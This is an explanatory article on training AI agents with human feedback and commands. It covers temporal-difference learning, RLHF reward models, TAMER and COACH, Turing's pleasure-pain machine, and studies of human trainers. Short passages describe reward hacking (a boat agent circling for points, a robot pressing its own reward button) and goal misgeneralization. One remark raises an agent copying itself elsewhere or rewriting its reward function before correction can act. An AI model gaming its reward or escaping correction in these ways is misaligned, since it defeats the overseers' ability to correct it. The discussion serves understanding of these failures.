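# Human feedback and verbal commands as reward signals for training general AI agents

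## How a reward signal trains an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Often another program computes the reward. For example, a chess agent gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for most of what people want from a machine, but a person can judge the agent's behavior instead, by pressing a button, speaking, or picking the better of two answers. Alan Turing sketched a machine with "pleasure" and "pain" inputs in 1948, and the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude train their models partly with a later version of this idea.

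The trainer is the person whose button presses, words or ratings produce the reward. The hardest questions about the method concern general agents, which are AI systems that plan and act across many kinds of task, including tasks they never trained on.

### A robot and a button

One example is a household robot whose owner carries a button. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar robot as a running example. The robot arrives with general training but still has to learn the habits of one home, such as where the mugs go and which tools belong in which room.

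At each step, the robot is in some state, which includes where it stands, what its gripper holds, and where the mugs are. Its cameras and sensors give it a partial reading of that state. It then takes an action, which could be as small as a voltage to one joint or as large as "pick up the mug". The state changes, and the learning algorithm receives a reward, r. For example, r could be 1 if the owner pressed the button during that step and 0 if she did not. The rule that maps states to actions is called the policy, and training changes the policy. Nobody shows the robot the right action, so it has to try different actions and find out which ones lead to a press.

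What the algorithm tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets. With γ = 0.9, a press on the tenth step from now counts about 39% as much as a press on the next step; with γ = 0.99, it counts about 91% as much. With γ = 0, only the next step counts.

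Reinforcement learning theory conventionally treats reward as something computed in the environment, outside the agent, where the agent cannot change it at will. But a robot with arms could press the reward button itself if the button is in the same house.

### Value and the temporal-difference rule

The owner presses rarely, so most steps bring a reward of 0 whether the robot is doing well or badly. Many algorithms therefore learn a value function, V. For each state, V(s) is an estimate of the return that will follow from s under the current policy. After every step the algorithm corrects the estimate by the temporal-difference rule:

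V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here, s is the state the robot has just left, s′ is the state it has arrived in, and r is the reward it received on the way. The arrow means "replace the left side with the right side". V(s) inside the bracket is the old estimate, and r + γV(s′) is a newer estimate of the same quantity, made one step later with one more piece of evidence. The bracket is the temporal-difference error, and α (alpha), a small positive number, sets how much of the error the algorithm corrects at once. A positive error means things turned out better than predicted. If the prediction was exactly right, the error is zero and the estimate doesn't change, even when the owner has just pressed the button.

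For example, suppose the robot carries a mug from the table to the dishwasher and puts it in, the owner presses the button, and the attempt ends. Let α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, and let all values start at 0. On the first attempt, moving from the table to the dishwasher changes nothing, because the move brings no reward and the dishwasher state has no value yet. Putting the mug in brings r = 1, which raises the value of standing at the dishwasher with a mug to 0.1. On the second attempt, the value of the table state rises to 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.1 − 0) = 0.009, and the value of the dishwasher state rises to 0.19. After many attempts, the table state's value settles near 0.9 and the dishwasher state's near 1.

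So value spreads backwards from the press, one step at a time. An algorithm could instead wait until the end of the evening, add up the presses and only then adjust every state along the way. The temporal-difference rule starts learning at once, at the price of learning one guess from another. (Which features of a real house would end up with high value, the clean kitchen or the button itself, is a harder matter than this toy suggests.)

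Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which earlier events, acts or thoughts get the credit for a reward, and the temporal-difference rule is one solution. A human trainer makes the problem harder. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020) point out in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* that a person always responds some time after the action, and that the response may refer to one moment or to a whole stretch of behaviour. If the owner takes two seconds to find the button, the robot may already be turning towards the bin, in which case the simple rule above credits the turn.

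### Agents that plan

The robot described so far learns from what it has done, but a model-based actor-critic agent can also judge plans it has not carried out. Its actor is a policy that proposes what to do, its critic is a value function, and its world-model is a learned representation of how the world works. To plan how to clean a kitchen, the agent generates candidate plans, uses the world-model to predict the situations each would lead to, and rates those situations with the value function. It then acts on the plan with the best rating. The owner presses or does not press only after the agent has acted, so the temporal-difference rule cannot correct the ratings until then.

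In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) emphasizes that an agent generally uses its learned value function to rate a plan that needs foresight, and that the reward function plays no part until the plan is over. In some designs, the world-model also predicts rewards along the way, but that prediction is learned too and can be wrong in the same way.

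### Turning comparisons into a reward

A reward button works only while a person operates it. A written reward function could replace the person, but Metz and colleagues remark that in many real problems, defining a valid one is as hard as solving the problem itself. The usual solution is to learn the reward function from human judgments. The learned function is called a reward model, and training against it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

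The judgments are mostly comparisons. In the standard set-up, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lays out, a language model produces two answers to the same query x, and a human annotator chooses the better one. Developers may collect all the comparisons beforehand, or keep collecting new ones as the model changes. To get from choices to numbers they assume that each answer y has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference:

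P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the whole collection of comparisons. Adding 100 to every score would change none of the probabilities. The scores rank answers to a query but have no fixed zero, unlike the owner's button, where 0 means that she did not press it.

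The reward model is usually a language model modified to output a score. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which introduces an open collection of human preference data, adds to Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct a layer that converts the model's internal representation at the last token into one number. It also trains models that first write a critique of the answer and then derive a score from that critique. This second method failed with the Llama model and worked only when training started from a model that reasons before it responds.

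The next stage is reinforcement learning. The language model answers a new set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The algorithm maximises the expected score minus a penalty, which is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the language model's probabilities have moved from their starting values. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a language model trained on the score alone tends to produce answers that score well but are not good.

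This is a much simpler version of the robot's problem. In Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised up to September 2026), the prompt is the state, the entire answer counts as a single action, one score arrives at the end, and the answer does not determine the next prompt. Developers usually set γ to 1. The long chains of states that make credit assignment difficult for the kitchen robot are mostly absent, though they return when training covers multi-turn conversations.

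Lambert reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, the template for the first ChatGPT, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI in 2024, used about a million preference pairs. Lambert describes RLHF in current language models as one training stage among several, used mainly for style and for preferences that are hard to put into rules. A growing share of the computation goes to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code runs. Several of the 2026 recipes train separate specialist models in this way and then distil them into one. Human judgment still supplies a smaller part of the reward than it did in 2023.

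Comparisons also capture only part of what people can communicate. Metz and colleagues call them a very limited form of feedback, and the robot's owner would surely want to demonstrate, correct and comment as well.

### Reward is not value

Four of the terms above are easy to confuse, and arguments about what trained agents will do often depend on that confusion. The reward signal is the number the learning algorithm receives at a given moment, such as the 1 it receives at 18:42. The reward function computes that number. For the robot, it is a line of code that returns 1 when the button is down. If that line is replaced with a network that has learned from the owner's past judgments, the reward function is now a reward model. The value function estimates how much reward is still to come, so it rates standing at the dishwasher with a mug highly even though no reward has arrived yet. The literature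 uses these names inconsistently. Byrnes lists "learned reward model" as another name for the value function, while Lambert treats the two as separate networks with separate training targets.

Confusing reward with value does more harm than mixing up their names. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives an example with three states, from joint work with Marklund and Infanger. An agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state with a reward of 0. Occasionally it can move to an intermediate state, with a reward of −1, and from there to a goal with a large reward M, before returning to the ordinary state for a long wait. The best policy is to pass through the intermediate state quickly. Suppose the designer gives the intermediate state a small bonus, M/20, because it leads to the goal. If M is 100 and the wait lasts about a thousand steps, going for the goal earns roughly 0.1 per step,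 while staying in the intermediate state earns 5. An agent that maximises this reward stays there for ever. Under the true reward it loses 1 at every step, the worst average any policy can get. Reducing the error does not solve the problem in general, because for any fixed proportion of value mixed into the reward, a large enough M and a long enough wait lead to the same outcome.

Human feedback is prone to this error because people judge behaviour partly by where it is heading. Van Roy interprets a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues as an example. People compared short clips of play in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. The agent trained on the resulting reward model climbed the ladder and stalled at the top. This is one interpretation of one game, but it closely matches the three-state case. To correct the error, Van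 Roy proposes changing the assumption about how people choose, so that a clip's score includes the value of the state in which it ends.

### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization

Specification gaming, or reward hacking, means earning high reward through behaviour the trainer did not want. The standard example is the boat-racing game *Coast Runners*. The developers wanted the agent to finish the course, but the reward came from hitting targets along the track, so the agent learned to circle and collect targets without ever finishing. The fault was in the reward function, not the learning algorithm. The developers could see the behaviour, edit the function and train again.

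Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent learns a goal that fits the training rewards but differs from the intended one in new situations. It can occur even if the reward function scored every training case correctly. For example, if the only objects on the table during training were dirty mugs, an agent that learned to clear the table would earn the same rewards as one that learned to wash dirty mugs. Their behavior would differ only when something else, such as a half-finished jigsaw, was left on the table.

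Byrnes, who holds that the human brain also runs a reinforcement learning algorithm, thinks the clearest examples come from people. Many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted. The brain's innate reward function would score the experience as good, but the learned value function rates the plan of taking the drug as bad, so they never take it. A person with alcoholism may go further and take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant and in effect edits the reward function to agree with the value function. This seems sensible to the person, but it looks different to a programmer who wrote the reward function and expected it to determine what the agent would pursue.

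When an agent carries out a bad plan, the reward that follows usually lowers the plan's rating for next time. Byrnes notes that this correction comes too late if the agent has already copied itself to another computer or rewritten its own reward function.

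## What a button press tells the learner

When the owner presses her button, the robot's learning algorithm receives a 1, and the algorithm's designer has to decide what that 1 means. It could mean that the kitchen is now in a good state, that the robot's last action was the right one, or only that the action was better than what the robot usually does. These interpretations lead to different learning rules, and weak praise can strengthen an action under one rule and weaken it under another.

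### Turing's pleasure and pain signals

In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory in London, Turing described a trainable "P-type machine" whose design included no theory of what the trainer meant. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of internal situations. It performs the action listed for that situation, and a control entry, 0 or 1, then determines which situation comes next. Most of the control entries are missing at the start, and training fills them in.

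Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, give a simplified version of Turing's example, with five situations and two actions, A and B:

| Situation | Control entry | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | uncertain | A |
| 2 | definite 0 | B |
| 3 | tentative 1 | B |
| 4 | uncertain | A |
| 5 | definite 1 | B |

If the entry for situation s is 0, the machine moves to the situation numbered by the remainder of 2s divided by 5. If the entry is 1, it uses 2s + 1 instead. Suppose the machine starts in situation 2. It does B, moves to situation 4 and does A. Situation 4 has no entry yet, so the machine picks a digit at random, say 0, and records it as tentative. That takes it to situation 3, where it does B, and a tentative 1 takes it back to situation 2. Left alone, the machine would repeat B, A, B forever.

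The trainer has two signals, pleasure and pain. Pleasure makes every tentative entry in the table definite. Pain erases every tentative entry, so the machine has to choose again when it next reaches those rows. With a 0 in rows 3 and 4 and a 1 in row 1, the machine would alternate between situations 3 and 1, and an observer would see B, A, B, A. A pain signal would clear rows 3 and 4 and might break the cycle, though the new choices could be no better. Turing's own five-situation machine fell into a B-A-B-A cycle, and he broke it with a pain signal.

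Pleasure and pain signals each act on all the tentative entries at once. A pleasure signal after a good action also makes permanent any tentative entries that had nothing to do with that action. Later pain cannot remove them, because it cancels only entries that are still tentative. The trainer has to do any credit assignment by choosing the right moment to press.

Turing nevertheless trained a larger P-type machine, on paper and with an added memory tape, until it was a universal machine, one that can carry out any computation a program can specify. He called the method "perhaps a little disappointing". He had first had to reconstruct the machine's internal situations, which nobody does when teaching a child, and only then could he use pleasure and pain to set the entries he wanted. This is closer to programming through two buttons than to teaching. Copeland and Proudfoot judge that the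 experiments did not succeed as a search for teaching policies, since the method demanded considerable intelligence from the trainer. They trace the success of later training algorithms to connection weights, which an algorithm can raise or lower a little at a time. (By 1950 Turing was arguing that a teacher would need language as well as rewards.)

### A sum, a verdict or an improvement

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a button press is a reward, and the agent tries to collect the largest discounted sum of presses. This has sometimes worked with human trainers. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) mentions a controller for a prosthetic arm and a chat-room agent that learned from many users. But the trainer has to make sure that the agent can't gain net reward by repeating a loop of behaviour, and few people think about praise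 in that way.

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, instead interpret the press as a judgment of the act alone. Their framework, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), fits a function to the trainer's past feedback to predict the number the trainer would send for each state and act. The agent takes the act with the highest prediction and looks no further ahead, as if γ were 0. This is reasonable if the trainer has already looked ahead. The owner praises the robot for picking up a dirty mug because she knows where the mug should go next. The method also takes little of the trainer's time. In the Tetris experiment, people from outside computer science practised for about ten minutes and then trained the agent for about fifteen.

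MacGlashan and colleagues think that praise also depends on what the trainer has come to expect from the agent. Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the average of Q over the available actions, weighted by how often the agent takes each one. The advantage is positive when an action is better than the agent's average in that state. As the agent starts choosing one action almost every time, V approaches that action's Q, and that action's advantage shrinks to zero.

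Suppose the robot holds a dirty mug. Putting it in the dishwasher is worth 1 and putting it on the floor is worth 0. If the robot chooses the dishwasher half the time, V is 0.5, so that choice earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Once it chooses the dishwasher 90 per cent of the time, the same choice earns only 0.1. The table adds a third act, worth 0.8, which the robot tries too rarely to affect the average.

| Act | Worth (Q) | Feedback when right 50% of the time | Feedback when right 90% of the time |
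|---|---|---|---|
| Mug in the dishwasher | 1 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Mug rinsed and left in the sink | 0.8 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Mug on the floor | 0 | −0.5 | −0.9 |

An owner might praise a clumsy robot for rinsing a mug but scold a competent one for the same thing. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that behaviour analysis teaches trainers to do this on purpose, rewarding an imperfect act while it is an improvement and punishing it later.

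An agent that adds up its presses gets little guidance from such an owner. Once the owner's expectations have caught up, an agent that is right with probability p receives average feedback per mug of p(1 − p) + (1 − p)(−p), which is 0 for every p. The robot's total is therefore the same on average whether it is right 90 per cent of the time or half the time. A success at a half-learned task would also bring 0.5, while a success at a task it gets right 90 per cent of the time would bring only 0.1.

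TAMER has a different problem with the same owner. Suppose the prediction for the dishwasher has settled at 0.5. Each press of 0.1 is then lower than predicted, so the prediction falls. If the algorithm corrects a fifth of the error each time, the prediction is 0.42 after one press and 0.26 after four. If the prediction for the sink had settled at 0.3 earlier, the robot now leaves the mug in the sink. Praise for using the dishwasher has made the robot behave worse, at least until a few scoldings at the sink send it back to the dishwasher.

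In COACH, the press changes the policy directly, and no prediction of the press is involved:

Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy, f is the trainer's feedback and π(s, a) is the probability of the act. The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that makes the act more probable. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the extra updates that frequent acts get. Any positive f, however small, makes the act more probable. If a robot chooses between the dishwasher and the floor by a softmax rule, which converts numerical preferences into probabilities, a success at the 50 per cent stage raises the preference for the dishwasher by 0.25α. At the 90 per cent stage, a success raises it by only 0.01α, while a mug on the floor lowers the preference for the floor by 0.81α, so learning concentrates on the remaining mistakes.

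On average, the update moves towards a higher return whenever f equals Q minus a number that depends only on the state, so the feedback need not be an exact advantage, and a trainer who sent Q itself would do just as well. MacGlashan and colleagues prove convergence to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, but their proof assumes that the trainer knows the agent's policy, which a person can only estimate by watching. Shah, Halpern and colleagues later found, in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, that COACH can behave sub-optimally under each of three kinds of feedback, including advantage feedback, and proposed a variant that they prove converges under all three. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to neural networks and compares it with the original and with a neural-network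 version of TAMER in a 3D game.

### How people use a reward control

Which interpretation is right depends partly on what people do, and they do several things at once. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) describes 18 people who tried to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie could turn, pick things up, put them down and use one object on another, in a kitchen with about 10,000 possible states. It learned by Q-learning, which is related to the temporal-difference rule and estimates Q for each act. Participants could use the mouse to send any number from −1 to 1 at any moment. They could also click on an object to show that the message was about it, but the learning algorithm ignored this information.

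The experimenters told participants that they could send feedback but could not tell Sophie what to do. They paid each person between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could later make alone. All but one of the 18 managed to teach the task. (A software error interrupted four sessions, so some of the analyses cover only 13 people.)

Many participants tried to tell Sophie what to do anyway, using a control meant for evaluative feedback. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf in front of Sophie. An empty bowl on a shelf is not an achievement to praise, and Thomaz and colleagues interpret these rewards as guidance, meaning roughly "use this next". Eight participants gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had last used. The algorithm credited all of these anticipatory rewards to what Sophie had just done, such as turning towards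 the shelf. The set-up may have encouraged participants to give guidance this way, because they had no other channel and the instructions described a click on an object as meaning "this is what I'm talking about".

People also praised much more than they scolded, with positive rewards making up 69.8 per cent of a participant's total on average. Most participants already gave more praise than punishment in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so Sophie's progress does not explain the pattern. In interviews, some said they believed the agent would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people may have stopped punishing because a Q-learning agent shows no immediate reaction to punishment, so Sophie seemed to ignore it. Whatever the cause, when people praise the agent to encourage it, the algorithm receives that praise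 as approval of the last action, and none of the learning rules above can distinguish the two.

Participants changed their methods over time. The ratio of rewards to actions rose over the first three quarters of training, and for many people it approached or passed one reward per action. Thomaz and colleagues had expected people to tire and send less feedback, as in earlier work. Participants said they sent more once they realised their feedback was helping. Many also tried the object rewards at first but stopped when they noticed that marking an object made no difference.

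*Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, Breazeal and colleagues, 2006) reports follow-up studies in which 200 people played modified versions of the game. Learning improved when the agent could use human guidance, and it became more efficient and robust when the agent treated praise and punishment asymmetrically. The original study had suggested some such modifications, including a separate mouse button for guidance and an agent that tries to undo its last action after negative feedback.

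MacGlashan and colleagues tested more directly whether feedback depends on the agent's policy. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green squares. After each step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to +50 (reward), but the dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two attempts, depending on the group, the dog walked straight through the green squares, took an "alright" route that avoided them by a detour, or took the best route. In the third and last attempt, every participant saw the "alright" route.

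The comparison rests on the first step of the last attempt, which was identical for everyone. People who had seen a bad dog improve gave it +9.8 on average. Those who had seen no change gave −18.3, and those who had seen a good dog get worse gave −10.8. An account in which feedback depends only on the act would predict the same average in all three groups, so the result is good evidence against it. (The paper does not state the number of participants.)

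The result fits the advantage formula less well. A dog that always takes the detour has an advantage of 0 when it takes the detour again, yet people gave that dog the lowest average score. The formula predicts the worst feedback for the dog that had got worse, but the difference between the steady and worsening groups was not statistically significant. People seem to respond to improvement and to grow impatient with a dog that keeps making the same mistake. The rising rate of feedback in Sophie's kitchen shows that trainers also respond to whether their own signals appear to work, which A = Q − V does not include.

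### Simulated trainers and a real robot

MacGlashan and colleagues replaced the human trainer with a program so they could compare the learning rules under controlled conditions. The agent had to cross an 8 by 5 grid to a goal worth +5, avoiding six squares on the direct route that were worth −1 each. They tested each of Q-learning, TAMER and COACH with three feedback schemes and ran each combination 99 times.

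| Feedback scheme | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task rewards only (+5 at the goal, −1 on a bad square) | Learned fastest | Could fail to learn | Poor at first; reasonable once feedback could reach earlier acts |
| Action feedback (as above, plus +1 for each correct move) | Failed, looping to avoid the end of the trial | Slightly the best | Good |
| Improvement feedback (the advantage under the agent's own policy) | Mostly floundered; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 attempts | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improved | Best |

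Each rule did best with the feedback it was designed for, so the experiment doesn't show which rule is best overall. It gives a rough measure of how badly each rule performs with the wrong kind of trainer, and only COACH reached at least reasonable behaviour under all three schemes. But the simulated trainer computed the advantage exactly from the learner's own policy, which no person could do.

The same researchers then tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose one of five actions about 30 times a second, and one co-author trained it with a Nintendo Wii controller that could send feedback of +1, +4 or −1. COACH learned all five behaviours, such as following a pink ball or going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that combined earlier lessons.

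One of those two used a technique from animal training. The trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lure it to the cylinder, and then gave a single reward of +4. COACH keeps a fading record of recent actions, called an eligibility trace, so the large reward strengthened the whole approach. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball to follow.

MacGlashan and colleagues also set up a case where weak praise made TAMER unlearn a behaviour. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it saw the ball and drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. The trainer taught it to stay with many rapid presses, which added up to a large reward, and then taught it to drive forward. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded this with one ordinary press, and the robot drove forward, because the press was so far below the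 reward TAMER predicted that its rating for staying fell below its rating for driving. Under COACH, the same press would have strengthened staying.

These trials show that the failure can happen on a physical robot, but not how often it would happen to an ordinary owner. The only trainer knew the algorithm well and deliberately gave the diminishing praise that suits COACH.

### What silence means

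The learning rules also differ in how they treat the owner not pressing anything, which is the case at most moments. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats silence as a reward of 0, which is less than expected wherever the value function has predicted a press. Suppose the kitchen robot has learned that standing at the dishwasher with a mug is worth 1. It puts the mug in while the owner is in the garden, and the attempt ends without a press. With α = 0.1, the temporal-difference rule lowers the value to 0.9, though the robot did nothing wrong.

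In COACH, feedback f of 0 leaves the policy unchanged, so an owner can gradually praise the robot less as it improves, and stop when she is satisfied, without undoing what she taught. TAMER treats zero like any other reward value, so a reward lower than the predicted one can count against an action.

But ignoring silence wastes information. If an owner nearly always praises good work, a missing press suggests she didn't like what she saw. Loftin and colleagues built this idea into Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL), an algorithm that treats feedback as evidence about the policy the trainer wants and can learn how often a given trainer gives explicit praise or punishment.

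An owner's silence can be strong evidence of whether a robot's act was right or wrong. An owner who praises 80 per cent of right acts and scolds 10 per cent of wrong ones is silent after 20 per cent of right acts and 90 per cent of wrong ones. If the robot initially assigns equal probability to right and wrong, her silence raises the probability that the act was wrong to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82 per cent. If she instead scolds 80 per cent of wrong acts and praises 10 per cent of right ones, her silence raises the probability that the act was right to about 82 per cent.

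The calculation assumes that the owner's habits stay the same as the robot learns. MacGlashan and colleagues object that SABL, like TAMER, treats feedback as independent of the agent's current policy. If the owner stops giving feedback because the robot now does everything well, her silence could therefore look like disapproval for a while. None of these methods can detect from the button alone whether she is still in the room.

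### Feedback in 2025 and 2026

Developers train current language-model agents mostly with the comparisons and automatic checks that Lambert describes, and rarely with a trainer's ongoing feedback on each action. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chatbots are closer to the owner's button. Silence is again hard to interpret, because a satisfied user may close the window without pressing either one.

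Like TAMER, a reward model learns to predict human judgments, but comparisons avoid one of TAMER's difficulties. If an annotator judges two answers to the same query against the same expectation V, the expectation cancels: (Q₁ − V) − (Q₂ − V) = Q₁ − Q₂. The annotator's expectation can therefore rise as the model improves without changing which answer they prefer.

The advantage is still used, but an algorithm now computes it. In group relative policy optimisation, a common method for training on checkable problems, the model writes several answers to one prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones score 0, a right answer's advantage is 0.5 when half the answers are right and 0.1 when nine out of ten are, before any rescaling. These numbers match the dishwasher example, but the algorithm can sample the model's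 policy directly, whereas the owner had to guess it by watching.

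## Commands that decide what will be rewarded

Two years after describing the P-type machine, Turing pointed out a limit on teaching by reward and punishment in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). If the teacher has no other way to communicate with the pupil, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the total number of rewards and punishments. For example, he thought a child would be very sore after learning the poem "Casabianca" by guessing the text, as in Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no".

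### What a sentence adds

A signal with two possible values carries at most one bit, so n signals carry at most n bits and can distinguish at most 2ⁿ lessons. The first line of "Casabianca", "The boy stood on the burning deck", has 33 characters including spaces. A pupil who knew no English, and for whom all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, would need 33 × log₂ 27, or about 157, yes-or-no answers to get it. Real presses usually carry less than a bit each. If the robot's owner presses after 90 per cent of its acts, the robot can mostly predict the press, and each act brings it only about 0.47 bits. (A slider with 101 positions, like the one in the virtual-dog experiment, could carry up to 6.7 bits, so Turing's count holds only for two-valued signals.)

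Suppose the kitchen robot knows 50 objects, 20 places and 5 times of day, and a task is any combination of the three, such as putting the blue mug on the top shelf after lunch. That makes 5,000 tasks. Thirteen presses could in principle identify one of them, since 2¹³ is 8,192, but each act would have to test about half of the remaining tasks, and it is hard to imagine an act that could. A robot that tries tasks one at a time, and gets a press only for the right one, needs about 2,500 attempts on average, whereas the owner can specify the task in one sentence.

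An order is useless to a pupil who doesn't know the language, so Turing proposed using reward and punishment to teach the machine to obey orders in some language, perhaps a symbolic one. The orders would arrive through "unemotional" channels, which carry neither reward nor punishment. He expected this to greatly reduce the number of rewards and punishments a teacher needed.

Turing also sketched a machine with built-in logic that follows commands without any reward. When the teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine records that the teacher said so. It combines this with another recorded fact, that everything the teacher says is true, and derives the order itself. It is built to carry out any order it derives this way, so it starts the homework. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a command usually changes what the agent will be rewarded for.

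### A reward function with the command in it

If c is the command, the reward function becomes R(s, a, c). The same outcome can now earn a reward under one command and nothing under another:

| Outcome | "Wash the mug" | "Put the mug in the cupboard" | "Leave the mug alone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean mug on the drying rack | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dirty mug in the cupboard | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dirty mug still on the table | 0 | 0 | 1 |

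The command is not itself good or bad news for the robot. It selects a column of the table. The policy and the value function need the command as an input too, because standing at the sink with a dirty mug is worth a lot under "wash the mug" and little under "leave the mug alone". What the robot learns about gripping mugs while obeying one command can still help it obey the others. (Words that come after the act, as praise or complaint, are a different kind of signal and closer to the button.)

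A programmer can fill in the table by writing one check per command if there are three commands, but not if the owner can say anything she likes. The agent also has to learn which column her words refer to.

### Learning the words from reward and punishment

In *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment*, published three years before COACH, MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues (2014) followed Turing's plan fairly literally. Their agent started with no knowledge of English. It moved around a simulated house with coloured rooms and pushed coloured chairs and bags between them. The designer supplied two task templates, "go to room r" and "take object o to room r". Filling in a template's blanks produces a reward function that returns 1 when the agent or the object is in the right room and 0 otherwise.

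When the trainer types a command, a statistical translation model, of a type designed for French and English, assigns a probability to every task that is possible in that house. The agent plans for the most probable task and sets off. After each step the trainer can reward, punish or do nothing, and the agent updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule:

Pr(t | s, a, f) ∝ Pr(t) × Pr(f | s, a, t)

Here t is a task, a is the step the agent took in state s, and f is the trainer's feedback. As in SABL, each press is evidence, in this case about which reward function the command meant.

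For their main experiment, MacGlashan and colleagues assumed a trainer who stays silent after 70 per cent of steps and misjudges a step 10 per cent of the time. The probability of a reward is then 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 after a right step and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 after a wrong one. If the agent considers the red room and the blue room equally likely and takes a step that makes sense only for the red one, a reward raises the red room's probability to 90 per cent. A second reward for such a step raises it to about 99 per cent. If another task becomes more probable than the current one, the agent immediately switches to it. After the session, the algorithm retrains the translation model on the command paired with each possible meaning, weighted by that meaning's final probability.

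Training took seven commands. The first four sent the agent to rooms of different colours, and the last three told it to take an object to a room, for example the blue chair to the yellow room. By those last three, the agent understood the command before it received any feedback. The trainer then gave five test commands in a new house containing a purple chair and a blue bag, combinations the agent had never seen. It carried out all five correctly, so it must have learned "purple" and "chair" separately.

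In a second run the trainer could only punish, so the researchers set the algorithm's assumed chance of silence after a wrong step to 5 per cent. Silence therefore counted as evidence for the current interpretation, as it does under SABL with an owner who mostly scolds. The agent misread two of the seven training commands, and the trainer gave no explicit feedback during the other five. The agent then got four of the five test commands right immediately and corrected itself on the fifth after one punishment.

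The test was tiny, and the only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew exactly how the algorithm would interpret a press. The agent also has to plan for every possible task before it moves, which MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge becomes intractable as the number of tasks grows.

### Learning to recognise success

The designer of the simulated house still had to write the functions that check whether a chair is in a room. For some commands, such functions would be tedious to write. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, give the example "build an L-like shape from red blocks". The L can lie anywhere and in any orientation, and the blue blocks don't matter. A programmer would have to spell out every case, even though a person recognises a correct answer at once.

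AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples) instead learns to check whether a command has been fulfilled. A network D takes a command c and an image of the state s, and outputs the probability that s fulfils c. The agent receives a reward of 1 when D(c, s) is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. D trains alongside the agent. Its positive examples come from a fixed set of commands paired with states that fulfil them, and its negative examples are states the agent reached while trying to follow the command. Training minimises −log D(c, s) over the positive examples and −log(1 − D(c, s)) over the negative ones.

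As the agent improves, more of the states used as negative examples are correct, so D learns to reject correct states and the agent gets worse. Bahdanau and colleagues avoided this by ranking the agent's states by D's output and dropping the top 75 per cent from the negative examples. When they dropped fewer, the agent learned faster at first, but its performance decayed after 100 to 200 million steps.

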